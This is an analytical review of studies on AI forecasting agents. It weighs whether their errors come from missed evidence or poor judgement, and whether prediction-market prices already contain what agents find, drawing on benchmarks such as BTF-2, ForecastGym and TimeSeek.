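Their main example of an agent taking a leader at his word is its 72% forecast of a new strike at Nigeria's universities. The agent had found the right press conference, where the union's president, Chris Piwuna, warned that any further strike would be total, with "no going back". It treated this warning as its main evidence. But Piwuna had also said that the union would meet after the two-week warning strike to decide when to begin an indefinite one. The agent noted halfway through its research that the union would meet again, but left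 this out of its final reasoning. A second run gave 75%.

FutureSearch's stronger system gave 30%. Both forecasters had evidence that talks had made progress on five of the union's seven demands, and that the Nigeria Labour Congress, a national federation of unions, had given the government four weeks to settle. The agent listed this ultimatum as a reason to expect a strike, while the stronger system treated it as a way for the lecturers' union to wait without losing face. The lecturers' union suspended its warning strike on 22 October and gave the government a month. In December the two sides signed an agreement that included a 40% pay rise.

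The two systems interpreted the same ultimatum differently, which is good evidence that their judgement differs. But judgement doesn't account for all of the 42-point gap. The stronger system also considered that the union usually allows several weeks after suspending a warning strike, and that Nigerian universities close for Christmas. The agent considered neither. It had never searched for the union's record in earlier disputes, and that may have caused some of its overconfidence.

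### Ten habits of good forecasters

Liptay and colleagues also looked for differences in what forecasters emphasise. They used a list of ten habits from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the first superforecasters. Training people in these habits had improved their accuracy by 6% to 12% in a randomised trial. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the rationale for every forecast and ranked the ten habits by prominence. The table shows how often each habit ranked in the top three.

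| Habit | FutureSearch's stronger system | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considering institutions' norms and procedures | 63.1% | 50.7% | 57.6% | 55.7% |
| Knowing the powerful people involved | 43.2% | 33.6% | 37.4% | 16.4% |
| Using comparison classes (base rates) | 38.9% | 34.1% | 36.5% | 24.4% |
| Hunting for information | 38.0% | 94.3% | 84.4% | 97.4% |
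| Asking why the forecast might prove wrong | 37.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Selecting the right questions | 28.1% | 39.6% | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Using mathematical or statistical models | 22.6% | 26.5% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Considering other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Adjusting and updating | 5.1% | 5.9% | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Allowing for wildcards | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The most striking difference is in "pre-mortems", or considering why the forecast might prove wrong. These were prominent in 38% of the stronger system's rationales and in under 10% of any single agent's. Liptay and colleagues conclude that better forecasters differ mainly in being more aware of the limits of their knowledge.

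This is weak evidence about how the forecasters think. Only three habits can make each rationale's top three, so including one pushes another out. The prompt asked the single agents to summarise their research, and information hunting accordingly made the top three in 84% to 97% of their rationales. The stronger system wrote to a designed structure, which could make some habits more prominent whether or not they affected the probability. Liptay and colleagues left information hunting and updating out of their main chart because the human experts thought the comparison was too unrealistic for both.

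Crowding out can't explain the whole difference. Excluding information hunting, pre-mortems still take about 14% of the stronger system's remaining places and about 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's. But pre-mortems could be more common in better forecasts without making them better. A causal test would add pre-mortems to an otherwise identical agent. The closest result to such a test is discouraging, since a longer prompt full of forecasting advice left the Claude Opus 4.6 agent's score at 0.131, the same as with the simple prompt.

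### Good evidence and poor predictions

Two studies of AI research separate finding evidence from drawing the right conclusion. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *RAP*, tested whether agents could follow shifts in "research attention", the share of a field's new papers on a given topic. They sorted 356,357 AI papers into fields and topics and measured each topic's share every six months. Agents could make up to 20 searches of papers from before a cutoff date. In the description task, they said whether a topic's share had risen or fallen in the half-year just ended. In the forecasting task, they predicted the same change as of six months earlier, before those papers existed. Guessing would be right half the time.

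| Model | Describing, no search | Describing, with search | Predicting, no search | Predicting, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 52.3% | 72.6% | 53.1% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 49.3% | 64.1% | 49.5% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 49.3% | 63.6% | 49.5% | 47.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50.0% | 55.0% | 49.8% | 46.9% |

Search made all four models better at describing recent changes and slightly worse at predicting the next ones. This doesn't establish that they found good evidence and failed to reason from it, because the papers that reveal a change don't exist when the forecast is due, and perhaps nobody could have predicted these changes from the earlier literature. Wu and colleagues included no human or statistical forecaster for comparison, which could have shown how predictable the changes were.

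The agents may have missed a tendency for changes in a topic's share to reverse. They had to predict the change from the latest half-year to the next. If the latest share is high by chance, the change from the previous half-year looks like a gain, and the next change is more likely to be a loss. If shares varied purely by chance around fixed levels, the direction would reverse two times in three. Real trends make reversals less common, but some reversal does seem to have occurred. In one experiment, GPT-6 Sol first assessed the recent change and then made its forecast. Its forecasts were eight to nine percentage points more accurate than simply repeating the assessment would have been. Since its forecasts were normally right only about 53% of the time, repeating the assessment would probably have been worse than guessing. Predicting the opposite of the recent change might have been more accurate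 than every agent in the table.

The description task gives more direct evidence of poor judgement. Wu and colleagues took the papers that each agent still had in view when it answered and counted them by topic. For Qwen3.8-27B, the count gave the right answer 76% of the time, while the model was right 64% of the time. For GPT-6 Sol, the figures were 77% and 73%. The count had an advantage because it used the same topic labels as the official answers, while the agents had to sort the papers themselves. Those labels are debatable, since when two researchers labelled 100 papers, their choices overlapped with the official labels for 78% and 63% of the papers. The true loss from poor judgement may therefore be smaller than these gaps.

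*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) set 500 broader tasks, such as predicting which line of AI research would gain momentum or ranking projects for a research team. The systems could read only papers from before a cutoff date. The study scored each answer from 0 to 1 on "traceability", how well those papers supported its main decisions, and on "alignment", how well the decisions matched later developments. With GPT-5.2, simple retrieval of papers scored 0.560 for traceability, and three research agent designs scored 0.642 to 0.653. Alignment improved much less, from 0.619 when the model read no papers to 0.636 to 0.648 with the agents.

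In one planning task, an agent's answer scored 0.892 for traceability but 0.200 for alignment. The agent had correctly found that researchers lacked good tools for evaluating embodied AI systems, such as robots. It ranked work on evaluation last because the tools were immature, while the reference answer ranked it first for the same reason. The low alignment score doesn't prove that the agent was wrong about the future, because language models drafted the reference answers, experts approved them, and a ranking of priorities is partly a matter of opinion.

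Tian and colleagues compared the answers with the references and found four common mistakes. Agents chose the wrong level of detail, confused causes with symptoms, recommended the wrong kind of action, or misjudged how mature a line of research would be by the target date. Wang and colleagues saw a related mistake on FABench, where models applied a reliable fact about one case to another. Tian's team then had the agents check for such mistakes after collecting evidence and before giving a final answer. One check required them to separate observed failures from their underlying causes. Alignment rose by 0.028 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.015 to 0.040. This gain is small, but slightly larger than the roughly 0.02 that the agents had gained on average over models that read no papers. Because it comes from an experiment, it supports the view better than any comparison of finished answers.

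### Missing facts that look like bad judgement

The main objection is that a forecast can look badly reasoned when the forecaster never found a decisive fact. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives an example from a related task, settling market questions after the event. Three agents had to decide whether the actor Glen Powell had hosted an episode of the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. They had ten sources that listed confirmed hosts, but none mentioned Powell, and all three agents wrongly concluded that he hadn't hosted. Their reasoning was sensible and the evidence looked complete, but a reviewer who saw only the answers might have blamed them for being too confident.

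One of the reasoning errors from BTF-2 is open to the same objection. The question was whether Brazil's lower house would approve a bill on recycling and reuse, the National Circular Economy Policy, by the end of 2025. Its leaders had scheduled a vote several times that year without holding it. The Claude Opus 4.6 agent gave the bill a 30% chance and the stronger system gave it 70%. The house passed it on 29 October, 12 days before Brazil hosted COP30, the United Nations climate summit. Liptay and colleagues classify the agent's mistake as a failure to see why the government wanted the bill passed at that moment. But the agent had made 17 searches about the bill's number and procedural status and none about the climate or the summit, so it hadn't found the evidence it needed to weigh that motive.

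The second run helps to separate the two explanations. A broader search found information about COP30 that the first run had missed, but this changed the forecast very little, and the agent still gave only 35%. It continued to rely on the record of postponed votes. It also gave a lot of weight to industry complaints from 11 September, though it had read about an agreement on 24 September that was meant to resolve them. The two problems also overlap, because deciding what to search for takes judgement. An agent that had asked itself what the government stood to gain would probably have searched for the summit.

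Most bad forecasts don't come with such a helpful second run. Liptay and colleagues ran the same agent eight times on 200 questions that had proved difficult for an earlier system. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the agent lacked a crucial page, whether it was unable to reason well enough, or whether the outcome was a real surprise.

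### What would support the view

If judgement is the main limit, a better model should forecast much more accurately than a weaker agent, even when it reads only the pages that the weaker agent collected. Experts who read the full records of failed forecasts should also usually find that the agent noted the decisive fact and then ignored it, as in the Nigerian case. The review of BTF-2 identified 24 reasoning errors but does not report how many were of this kind.

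Agents should also make more errors when they have to interpret the evidence, such as a minister's promise or a union's threat, than when an official figure nearly settles the question. Checks like those in *ForeSci* should improve probability forecasts without any new searches. And a forecaster with better judgement should be able to beat the market price using public evidence alone, which would be very hard if traders had already weighed that evidence correctly.

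## The view that market prices already contain what agents find

An agent may gain little from finding more evidence or judging it better when a prediction market covers the question. Traders read the same news, and they lose money when they judge it badly. If the price already reflects that news, an agent can do no better than use the price as its forecast.

### Why a price should summarise public information

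Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and sells for 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 40% expects to gain 10 cents per contract by buying, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 20% expects to gain the same amount by selling, which pushes the price down. The price therefore combines what many people know. The magazine Asterisk (2026) traces this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices bring together scattered knowledge better than any central planner. A thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), uses market prices in place of the true probabilities of events, which nobody can observe.

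Prices do respond to news. Alur and colleagues show that after Elon Musk announced on 27 June 2025 that xAI would release its Grok 4 model just after 4 July, the market's probability of a release by the end of the year jumped to between 95% and 99%. Live sport allows a more systematic test, because each score or turnover becomes public at a known second. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) reports that prices on Kalshi moved quickly and in the right direction during games, but could move too little when the market was not liquid, meaning that it had too few buyers and sellers for people to trade without moving the price much.

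A price is still not exactly a probability. Traders pay fees, and they buy at a slightly higher price than they can sell at. Tao and colleagues give Kalshi's fee on a contract priced at c dollars as 0.07 × c × (1 − c), or about 1.5 cents on a 30-cent contract. If a price is wrong by less than these costs, nobody gains by correcting it. Traders also differ in how much risk they will accept, so the price need not equal their average belief, as *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) notes. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), an analysis of 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts, concludes that the same price can mean different things depending on the subject, the time left and the amount of trading.

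Afifi and colleagues claim that no forecasting system reliably beats the market without private information. If they are right, an agent that has seen the market price should gain almost nothing from searching, and combining its forecast with the price should be no more accurate than using the price alone.

### What happens when the agent sees the price

Alur and colleagues tested the effect of searching directly. They ran their forecaster on the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from forecasting platforms, with and without search and with and without the price. These are the Brier scores:

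| | Price hidden | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Agent-directed search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. Showing the price to the model that could not search improved the model's score by 0.013, or 42% of the improvement from searching, but the model still did worse than the price alone. The best language-model forecaster in the original ForecastBench study also saw the price and did worse than it, scoring 0.109 on these questions.

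But search helped almost as much with the price shown (0.028) as with it hidden (0.031). If the price had contained what the agent found, the gain should have mostly disappeared when the price was shown. This is the best single result against the view, but it calls for caution. The agent's lead over the price could be luck, since there were only 76 questions and even the superforecasters' slightly larger lead was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Some of the "market prices" also came from crowds with no money at stake, because ForecastBench takes questions from Manifold, where people bet play money, and Metaculus, where they don't bet at all, as well as from Polymarket.

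A visible price also makes good and bad researchers look more alike. Suppose one agent puts an event at 20% and another at 60%, then both see a price of 40% and move halfway towards it, to 30% and 50%. If the event happens, the difference between their Brier scores is 0.24 instead of 0.48, although their research hasn't changed.

When Afifi and colleagues made the market price available on their Polymarket questions, every model's forecasts moved towards it. The models then scored between 0.186 and 0.215, against 0.189 for the price itself, and none reliably beat it. Hiding the price worsened the scores of the Claude and Gemini models by 0.055 to 0.075, and those of the small Qwen model by about 0.04, whether or not it had been through their training. These losses in score are several times larger than any effect of the training.

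These effects are also large enough to change the ranking. With the price hidden, the trained Qwen model narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5. Subtracting the effect of hiding the price puts the trained model at about 0.21, near the bottom of the range, and Claude Opus 4.5 between 0.18 and 0.20. The difference may have little to do with research. When the trained model forecast whether Donald Trump would meet Iran, it could have looked up the market price but never did.

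These results fit the view better than those from ForecastBench, since the models could search and see the market price and still did not beat it. But they had so little to read that the experiment mainly shows that the market price is more accurate than forecasts based on poor research.

### Whether an agent's forecast improves on the price

An agent can be less accurate than the market and still know something that the price leaves out. The usual test is to mix the two forecasts and see whether the mixture beats the price. Let A be the agent's Brier score, M the market's, and D the average squared difference between their forecasts. If the agent's forecast gets weight w and the price gets the rest, the mixture scores exactly

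wA + (1 − w)M − w(1 − w)D.

Some mixture is therefore more accurate than the price whenever A − M is smaller than D. A forecaster that is less accurate than the price can still help if the two disagree enough, because some of their errors then cancel.

Alur and colleagues ran this test, as did Tao and colleagues. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also ran it in *Forecasting Future Language*, which studied "mention markets", where people bet on whether a company will say a given word on its next earnings call.

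| Test | Questions | Market price | Agent or model | Best reported mixture | Weight on agent or model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions | 76 | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.87 |
| MarketLiquid | 1,610 | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| Mention markets | 856 | 0.140 | 0.147 | 0.139 | 0.30 |
| ForecastGym | 144 | 0.176 | 0.219 | 0.179 | 0.20 |

MarketLiquid gives the best evidence that agents add something. The price scored better than the agent, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), and the best mixture of the two beat both. That mixture gave the agent a third of the weight, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.47. The interval may be too narrow, because each market supplied five related questions, but its lower end is well above zero. The reported scores imply that D was about 0.044, which means the agent and the price typically differed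 by about 21 percentage points. Mixing helped because the agent's disadvantage of 0.015 was much smaller than D.

In ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues averaged four models' forecasts and mixed the average with the price, at weights of 0.5 and 0.2. Both mixtures did worse than the price alone. Their scores imply a D of about 0.034. The models' average was 0.043 worse than the market, which is more than D, so no positive weight would have improved on the price. The models disagreed with the price nearly as much as the agent did on MarketLiquid, but they were less often right when they disagreed. The models were about as well calibrated as the market but had half its discrimination.

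Tao and colleagues also simulated betting a dollar on a model's side whenever its forecast differed from the market price by more than five percentage points, then selling two days later. These trades lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar after costs, because prices tended to move further from the model's forecast. When the researchers showed the prices to one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gap between its forecasts and the prices shrank by about half. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the price's, and its own trades made no significant profit.

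The mention-market result is weaker than it looks. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the transcript of the company's previous call, up to 100 news items and the price from a week before the call. When the prompt presented the price as just another piece of evidence, the model scored 0.167. When told to start from the price and adjust for the other evidence, it scored 0.147, still worse than the price alone. Mixing that forecast with the price, at 70% weight on the price, produced a gain of 0.001. By a rough calculation, that gain is no larger than its standard error, even before accounting for the 856 contracts coming from only 70 calls. Kim and colleagues also report the market's score as 0.1441 in one place and 0.1402 elsewhere, a difference almost four times the gain. One of the researchers works at Kalshi, which runs these markets.

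The results suggest that the model helps most when the market is unsure. On 38 contracts, the price was between 50% and 70% and the model's forecast was below 50%. The model was closer to the outcome on 22 of them, which could easily be chance. When the price was above 70% and the model's forecast was below 50%, the model was right in only 1 of 14 cases.

FABench has no mixture test, but it compares recent agents directly with the market price. Wang and colleagues linked 54 of its 287 questions to a Polymarket contract and recorded the price about a minute before the cutoff. With search, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it on the Brier Index, and the best three were slightly ahead. Without search, all eight scored 1.8 to 10.8 points below the market. This suggests that the agents found much of the public information in the price, but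 it doesn't show that they found anything more. Two runs of the same model on 233 questions could differ by one to three points through chance, so a 2.7-point lead on 54 questions is weak evidence of an advantage over the market.

### Timing and uncertainty

An efficient price should be hardest to beat after traders have had time to trade. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested this on 150 Kalshi markets that settled after October 2025. Ten models forecast each market at five points while it was open, with and without search, and without being given its price. The table gives skill scores for some of the models with search. A skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's, so +0.10 means the model's error was 10% smaller than the market's, and −0.10 means it was 10% larger.

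| Model | Just after opening | 25% of the way | Halfway | 75% of the way | Just before closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.118 | −0.022 | −0.311 | −0.579 | −0.942 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.084 | −0.250 | −0.373 | −0.510 | −0.734 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.132 | −0.401 | −0.955 | −1.018 | −1.334 |

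Four of the ten models beat the opening price, and none beat the closing one. The last column makes the change look larger than it is, because the market's error is small near the close, so even a modest gap produces a large ratio. But the strongest models were already behind the market at the halfway point.

The models also did better when traders were unsure. With prices between 40% and 60%, seven of the ten beat the market, and Claude Opus 4.5's error was 30% smaller than the market's. With prices below 10% or above 90%, all ten did worse than the market. When Claude differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points, it was closer to the outcome 81% of the time on the uncertain markets and only 20% of the time on the near-certain ones. An agent could use this pattern to decide when to trust a price over its own research.

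Leakage could produce much the same pattern. The agents searched the live web after the events had happened, with only a date filter to keep out later pages. A leaked outcome would help most when the market price was least informative, which is early on and at prices near 50%. Leakage can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 beat the opening price without any search (+0.125) and did slightly worse with search. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, and a single stage covers only 150 markets.

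Search improved every model's overall score but worsened scores in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. Four of those six were at the opening or the 25% mark, when there may have been little useful news to find. Search helped all ten models on economic statistics and sport but hurt seven of them on politics. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on politics without search, but with search its error was 48% larger than the market's.

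### Why the studies disagree

Liquidity probably explains part of the conflict. The best evidence comes from Alur and colleagues, who ran the same system on two question sets. It beat the market price on the ForecastBench questions, some of which came from platforms without real money, and lost to it on MarketLiquid, where at least 5,000 contracts had changed hands in every market. Wang and colleagues set no minimum trading volume for the contracts they took from Polymarket, and half had traded less than about $10,400 in total. Matching the price of a thinly traded contract is much easier than matching the price of a busy one. However, trading volume is only a rough guide to how accurate a price is. In Asterisk's analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket, busier markets were more accurate only among those lasting at least 90 days.

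The sample sizes also support the view. Agents matched or beat the price in tests of 54, 64 and 76 questions, but the price beat the agents in all the larger tests. The 64-question test was Alur and colleagues' live test, in which the agent scored 0.100 and the price 0.111.

The timing of the questions also fits. Every ForecastGym question was due to close within 14 days, when TimeSeek would predict a strong market, while the typical FABench question had about two months to run. ForecastGym's models came within 0.004 of the market on standard sports bets and fell behind almost entirely on other questions, such as album sales, review scores and awards. In TimeSeek, too, the best model beat the market on sport, but no model beat it on politics or financial markets.

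Differences in model age do not explain much of the difference between these results. ForecastGym's models were about a year newer than the o3 model behind the MarketLiquid agent, yet they trailed the market price by more. They were mostly cheaper models, though, and read stored search results without following up leads. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released after the questions had settled, did worse than the market, scoring 0.208 against 0.176. FABench used stronger models that did their own research, but compared them with prices from thinly traded markets. The fairest test would give one of the strongest current models both unrestricted search and the price of a busy market, but none of these studies did so.

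Some prices lag behind the news. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) calls a price "stale" if it stays the same after public information that should have changed it. One ForecastGym question was whether a new release would score above 90 on the review site Metacritic. Scores above 90 appeared the day after release, and all the models raised their forecasts sharply while the price stayed below 50%. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a Kalshi market on which American football team the quarterback Kirk Cousins would join. A model beat the price by combining reports from the same day. In another market, on January rainfall in Dallas, the model detected that prices implied a higher chance of passing a high threshold than a lower one, which is impossible. These successes are hand-picked, but they show that reading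 the news and checking related prices against each other can sometimes help a model beat the market.

### Questions without a useful price

The advice to look up the price and stop also assumes that a useful market exists for the question. Asterisk's analysis finds that about 90% of the money traded on Kalshi goes on sport, and more than 80% of Polymarket's goes on sport, cryptocurrency prices or elections. Its author, who heads FutureSearch, which sells a rival product, judged 6,797 of about 194,000 markets on the two sites from January 2024 to March 2026 to be potentially useful for anything besides betting. That judgement is partly a matter of taste, but a much more generous one would still exclude most of the markets.

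Even in the markets that help people interpret economic and political news, 85% of the money is on US interest rates, which futures traders and professional economists already forecast. Health and climate questions attract few traders. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly markets on Covid cases and vaccinations, which averaged $8,000 each. In one, traders bet on whether Germany would record more than 35,000 cases in the week ending 28 December. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the price implied a 3% chance, but Germany did exceed 35,000. According to the analysis, a story must already be big to attract enough traders, so markets are better at tracking a known risk than at spotting a new one.

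Busy markets depend on research too. If every trader only looked up the price, it would not change when news arrived. An agent that copies the price relies on other people, or other agents, to have done the research.

Wang and colleagues found few market prices that an agent could copy to answer the questions in FABench. They had language models write 254 questions about widely followed events, such as company results, central-bank decisions and drug approvals, then ran 249 keyword searches for Polymarket contracts on the same events. They found matches for 21 questions, but only two of those contracts had exactly the same rules. The other 19 used a different source to settle the question or treated a postponement differently, so an agent that copied their prices would have been answering a slightly different question.

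## Do agents miss public facts or misread them?

A score alone can't show whether an agent missed the decisive fact or found it and misjudged it. More detailed statistics computed from the forecasts don't help much either. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), for example, splits differences in Brier score into bias, information and noise, but a forecaster can gain "information" in this sense by finding a new fact or by making better use of one it already had.

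Distinguishing missed facts from misread ones takes an experiment with two parts. When several models read the same evidence, their scores can differ only because of how they reason and what they already knew. When one model reads different sets of evidence, its scores differ because of what it read. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) uses a "full-information reader", which is the same model given all the evidence. If the model does much better with all the evidence, it was missing some before. If it still falls short of the best forecast that the evidence allows, it is misusing what it has. For real events, nobody can list all the public evidence, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as what a different search service or agent found.

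### Four search services, one set of questions

ForecastGym runs both halves of the experiment on real questions. Every two days from 14 September 2026, Tao and colleagues sent queries about each open question to four commercial search services and stored the results. Serper returns Google's ranked results. Tavily and Parallel serve language-model agents and return page text or excerpts that match the query. Exa searches its own index by meaning instead of by keyword. Tao and colleagues stopped collecting results when the event began, the deadline passed or the market settled, so the stored results could not include the outcome, which later searches often reveal.

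This produced 614 snapshots, each holding what the services returned for one question on one day. The services received the same initial queries, but about four in five web addresses came from only one service. Once the outcomes were known, Tao and colleagues had each model read one service's snapshots in date order and give a probability at each. The models kept short notes between snapshots but could not search further or open a page in full.

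These are the Brier scores at the last snapshot:

| Model reading Tavily's results | Score | Service read by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | Parallel | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | Exa | 0.213 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.220 | Tavily | 0.218 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | Serper | 0.255 |

Changing the search service moved the score by up to 0.043, and changing the model moved it by up to 0.027. Tao and colleagues conclude that the evidence can matter as much as the model. But most of each range comes from one outlier. Without Serper, the services differ by only 0.006, and without Claude Sonnet 5, the models differ by only 0.003.

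Serper's results were the least relevant of the four, with 42% of items matching the question by a simple word count, against 66% for Tavily. But Serper is much cheaper, at $1 per 1,000 requests against Tavily's $16. The models could not open pages, so they probably got less from Serper's list of Google results than from a service that returns page text. FABench's agents also search through Serper, but they can read the pages it finds, so using it may hurt them less.

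It is harder to tell whether Claude Sonnet 5's poor score came from missing facts or misreading them. When forecasting whether the Philadelphia Eagles would beat the Tennessee Titans at American football, it mistook undated pages about a 2018 win for news of the coming game. The other three models read the same pages correctly, so this was a misreading. But Tavily supplies no publication dates. When Tao and colleagues switched the models to Exa, which dates about 39% of its results, Claude Sonnet 5 improved significantly and came close to the others, so clearer labelling may have prevented some of its errors.

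The two ranges also depend on which models and services are compared. ForecastGym's four models are similar in ability, while Prophet Arena included weaker ones, and its scores on identical reports ranged from 0.184 to 0.303. In FABench, Wang and colleagues switched the same eight models from the news archive to the screened web, which raised the Brier Index by 0.9 points on average, or roughly 0.008 in Brier terms. Of 233 questions that every model answered, only 24 showed a consistent difference between the two sources, and chance alone would produce about eight. So it seems to matter little which of two decent sources an agent uses. Having no source matters far more, as Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.300 on ForecastGym without any evidence and 0.218 with evidence from Tavily.

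### Where traders knew better

ForecastGym's models had worse Brier scores than the market price on average, but only because of 111 snapshots (19%) in which they trailed it by more than 0.1. On the remaining snapshots, the models did slightly better than the price on average.

Tao and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the outcome of each of these cases and asked it to name a fact, available at the time, that would have improved the forecast. Gemini then checked the evidence that the forecasting model had read for that fact. If the fact was there, the case counted as a misreading. If not, Gemini checked, in order, the results that the researchers had hidden for showing market prices, the other services' results, and later Tavily results with an early enough date. If the fact was in none of these, Gemini classified it as lying outside the text that search services cover, or classified the case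 as one where nothing public had pointed to the outcome.

By these labels, missed public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading. The largest single cause was a public fact missing from the model's evidence, usually because another service had returned it or no query had covered it.

On a question about the Panama Canal, three of the four models found the relevant fact but misread what it implied. All four read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226 ships through in the week concerned. For the answer to be yes, more than 225 ships had to pass, so the canal had to use every slot. The three models still put the chance at 43% to 60%, while the market put it at 6%.

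Another question was how many units a new album would sell in its first week. Every service returned projections of 46,000 or fewer. Traders gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. The useful evidence was in sales tracking and streaming counts, which these searches did not reach. More searches of the same kind would not have helped, because an agent would have needed access to the data itself.

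### How far to trust the labels

The three-to-one ratio relies on labels from one model, Gemini, which was also one of the four forecasters. Gemini had access to the outcomes when labelling, so its labels were open to hindsight bias. The other services together returned about twice as many pages per snapshot as the forecasting model had seen, which gave Gemini more pages outside that model's evidence than inside it where it could find a fact that fitted the outcome. And if Gemini failed to recognize why a passage mattered when forecasting, it may have failed again when labelling. Both problems would exaggerate the share of missed facts.

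The order of the search creates the opposite bias. Gemini checked the model's own evidence first, so a fact that appeared both there and elsewhere counted as a misreading. We can't tell which bias is larger. Tao and colleagues do not report checking the labels against human labels. The 111 snapshots also come from only 49 questions, so a few questions could have a large effect on the ratio.

Gemini found no case in which a page existed but the search service had not yet indexed it. This minor result is probably an artefact, because Gemini looked for such cases among later Tavily results with early publication dates, and Tavily does not supply dates.

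Gemini also labelled each snapshot by whether the evidence pointed towards the eventual outcome, against it, or both ways. On the 310 snapshots where the evidence pointed towards the outcome, the four models scored between 0.120 and 0.140, and the market scored 0.137. Where the evidence was mixed, the models scored between 0.266 and 0.301, and the market scored 0.222. The first result fits the missing-evidence view, since the models did well when they had helpful evidence. The second fits either view, because traders may have had better information or may have been better at weighing conflicting reports.

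ForecastGym's design also makes models miss facts more often than a working agent would. The models read only what a fixed procedure collected, so a model that read an old sales projection could not search for newer figures. The ratio might differ for an agent that did its own research. Such an agent might miss fewer facts, and misreadings would then make up a larger share of its remaining errors.

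### A check that needs no judge

The study of AI research topics by Wu and colleagues allows a similar split between missed and misread evidence, without relying on anyone's opinion about which fact was decisive. In its description task, a count of the papers an agent had in view was right more often than the agent was. The difference is the accuracy the agent lost in reading the papers. The count's errors arose because the papers did not represent the field.

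| Model | Count of papers in view was right | Model was right | Shortfall of the count from 100% | Further loss by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.0% | 72.6% | 23.0 points | 4.4 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 64.6% | 24.2 points | 11.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76.2% | 63.6% | 23.8 points | 12.6 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.5% | 56.2% | 33.5 points | 10.3 points |

Unrepresentative papers hurt the agents' results two to five times as much as misreading did, in line with ForecastGym's ratio. Because the count uses the official topic labels, it may even overstate the harm from misreading. The task covers the recent past, though, so it doesn't test the harder step of turning a good description into a good forecast.

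The table also shows that whether agents miss facts or misread them depends on the model. GPT-6 Sol, DeepSeek and Qwen had almost equally useful papers to read, but GPT-6 Sol made much better use of them. Better search queries might not have helped GPT-6 Sol much, since it was right 69.8% of the time with queries that Wu and colleagues fixed in advance, nearly as often as with its own.

### Swapping the agent's research for a summary

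BTF-2 offers a larger comparison, with 1,417 questions. Liptay and colleagues first had four models do their own research on each question in the frozen corpus. They then gave all four the same written research summary for each question and did not let them search. Lower calibration error and higher discrimination are better.

| Model | Own research: Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Supplied summaries: Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
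|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.153 | 0.015 | 0.061 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.156 | 0.026 | 0.068 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.163 | 0.020 | 0.056 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse without its own research, going from 0.012 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.012 behind, while the other three models barely changed. FutureSearch states its interpretation in the title *Opus 4.6 does better research, Gemini 3.1 has better judgment*. Its separate test on web research tasks with known answers supports the claim about research, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 0.553 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.478.

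The scores of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 stayed steady because two large changes cancelled out. Both models became much better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, so the summaries probably contained useful evidence that the models had failed to find. But their calibration worsened by about as much, and Liptay and colleagues could not explain why.

Discrimination gives the clearest support for the view that agents miss evidence rather than misread it. It ranged from 0.039 to 0.073 across models when they did their own research, but only from 0.056 to 0.069 when they all read the same summaries. The gap between the best and worst models shrank by more than half.

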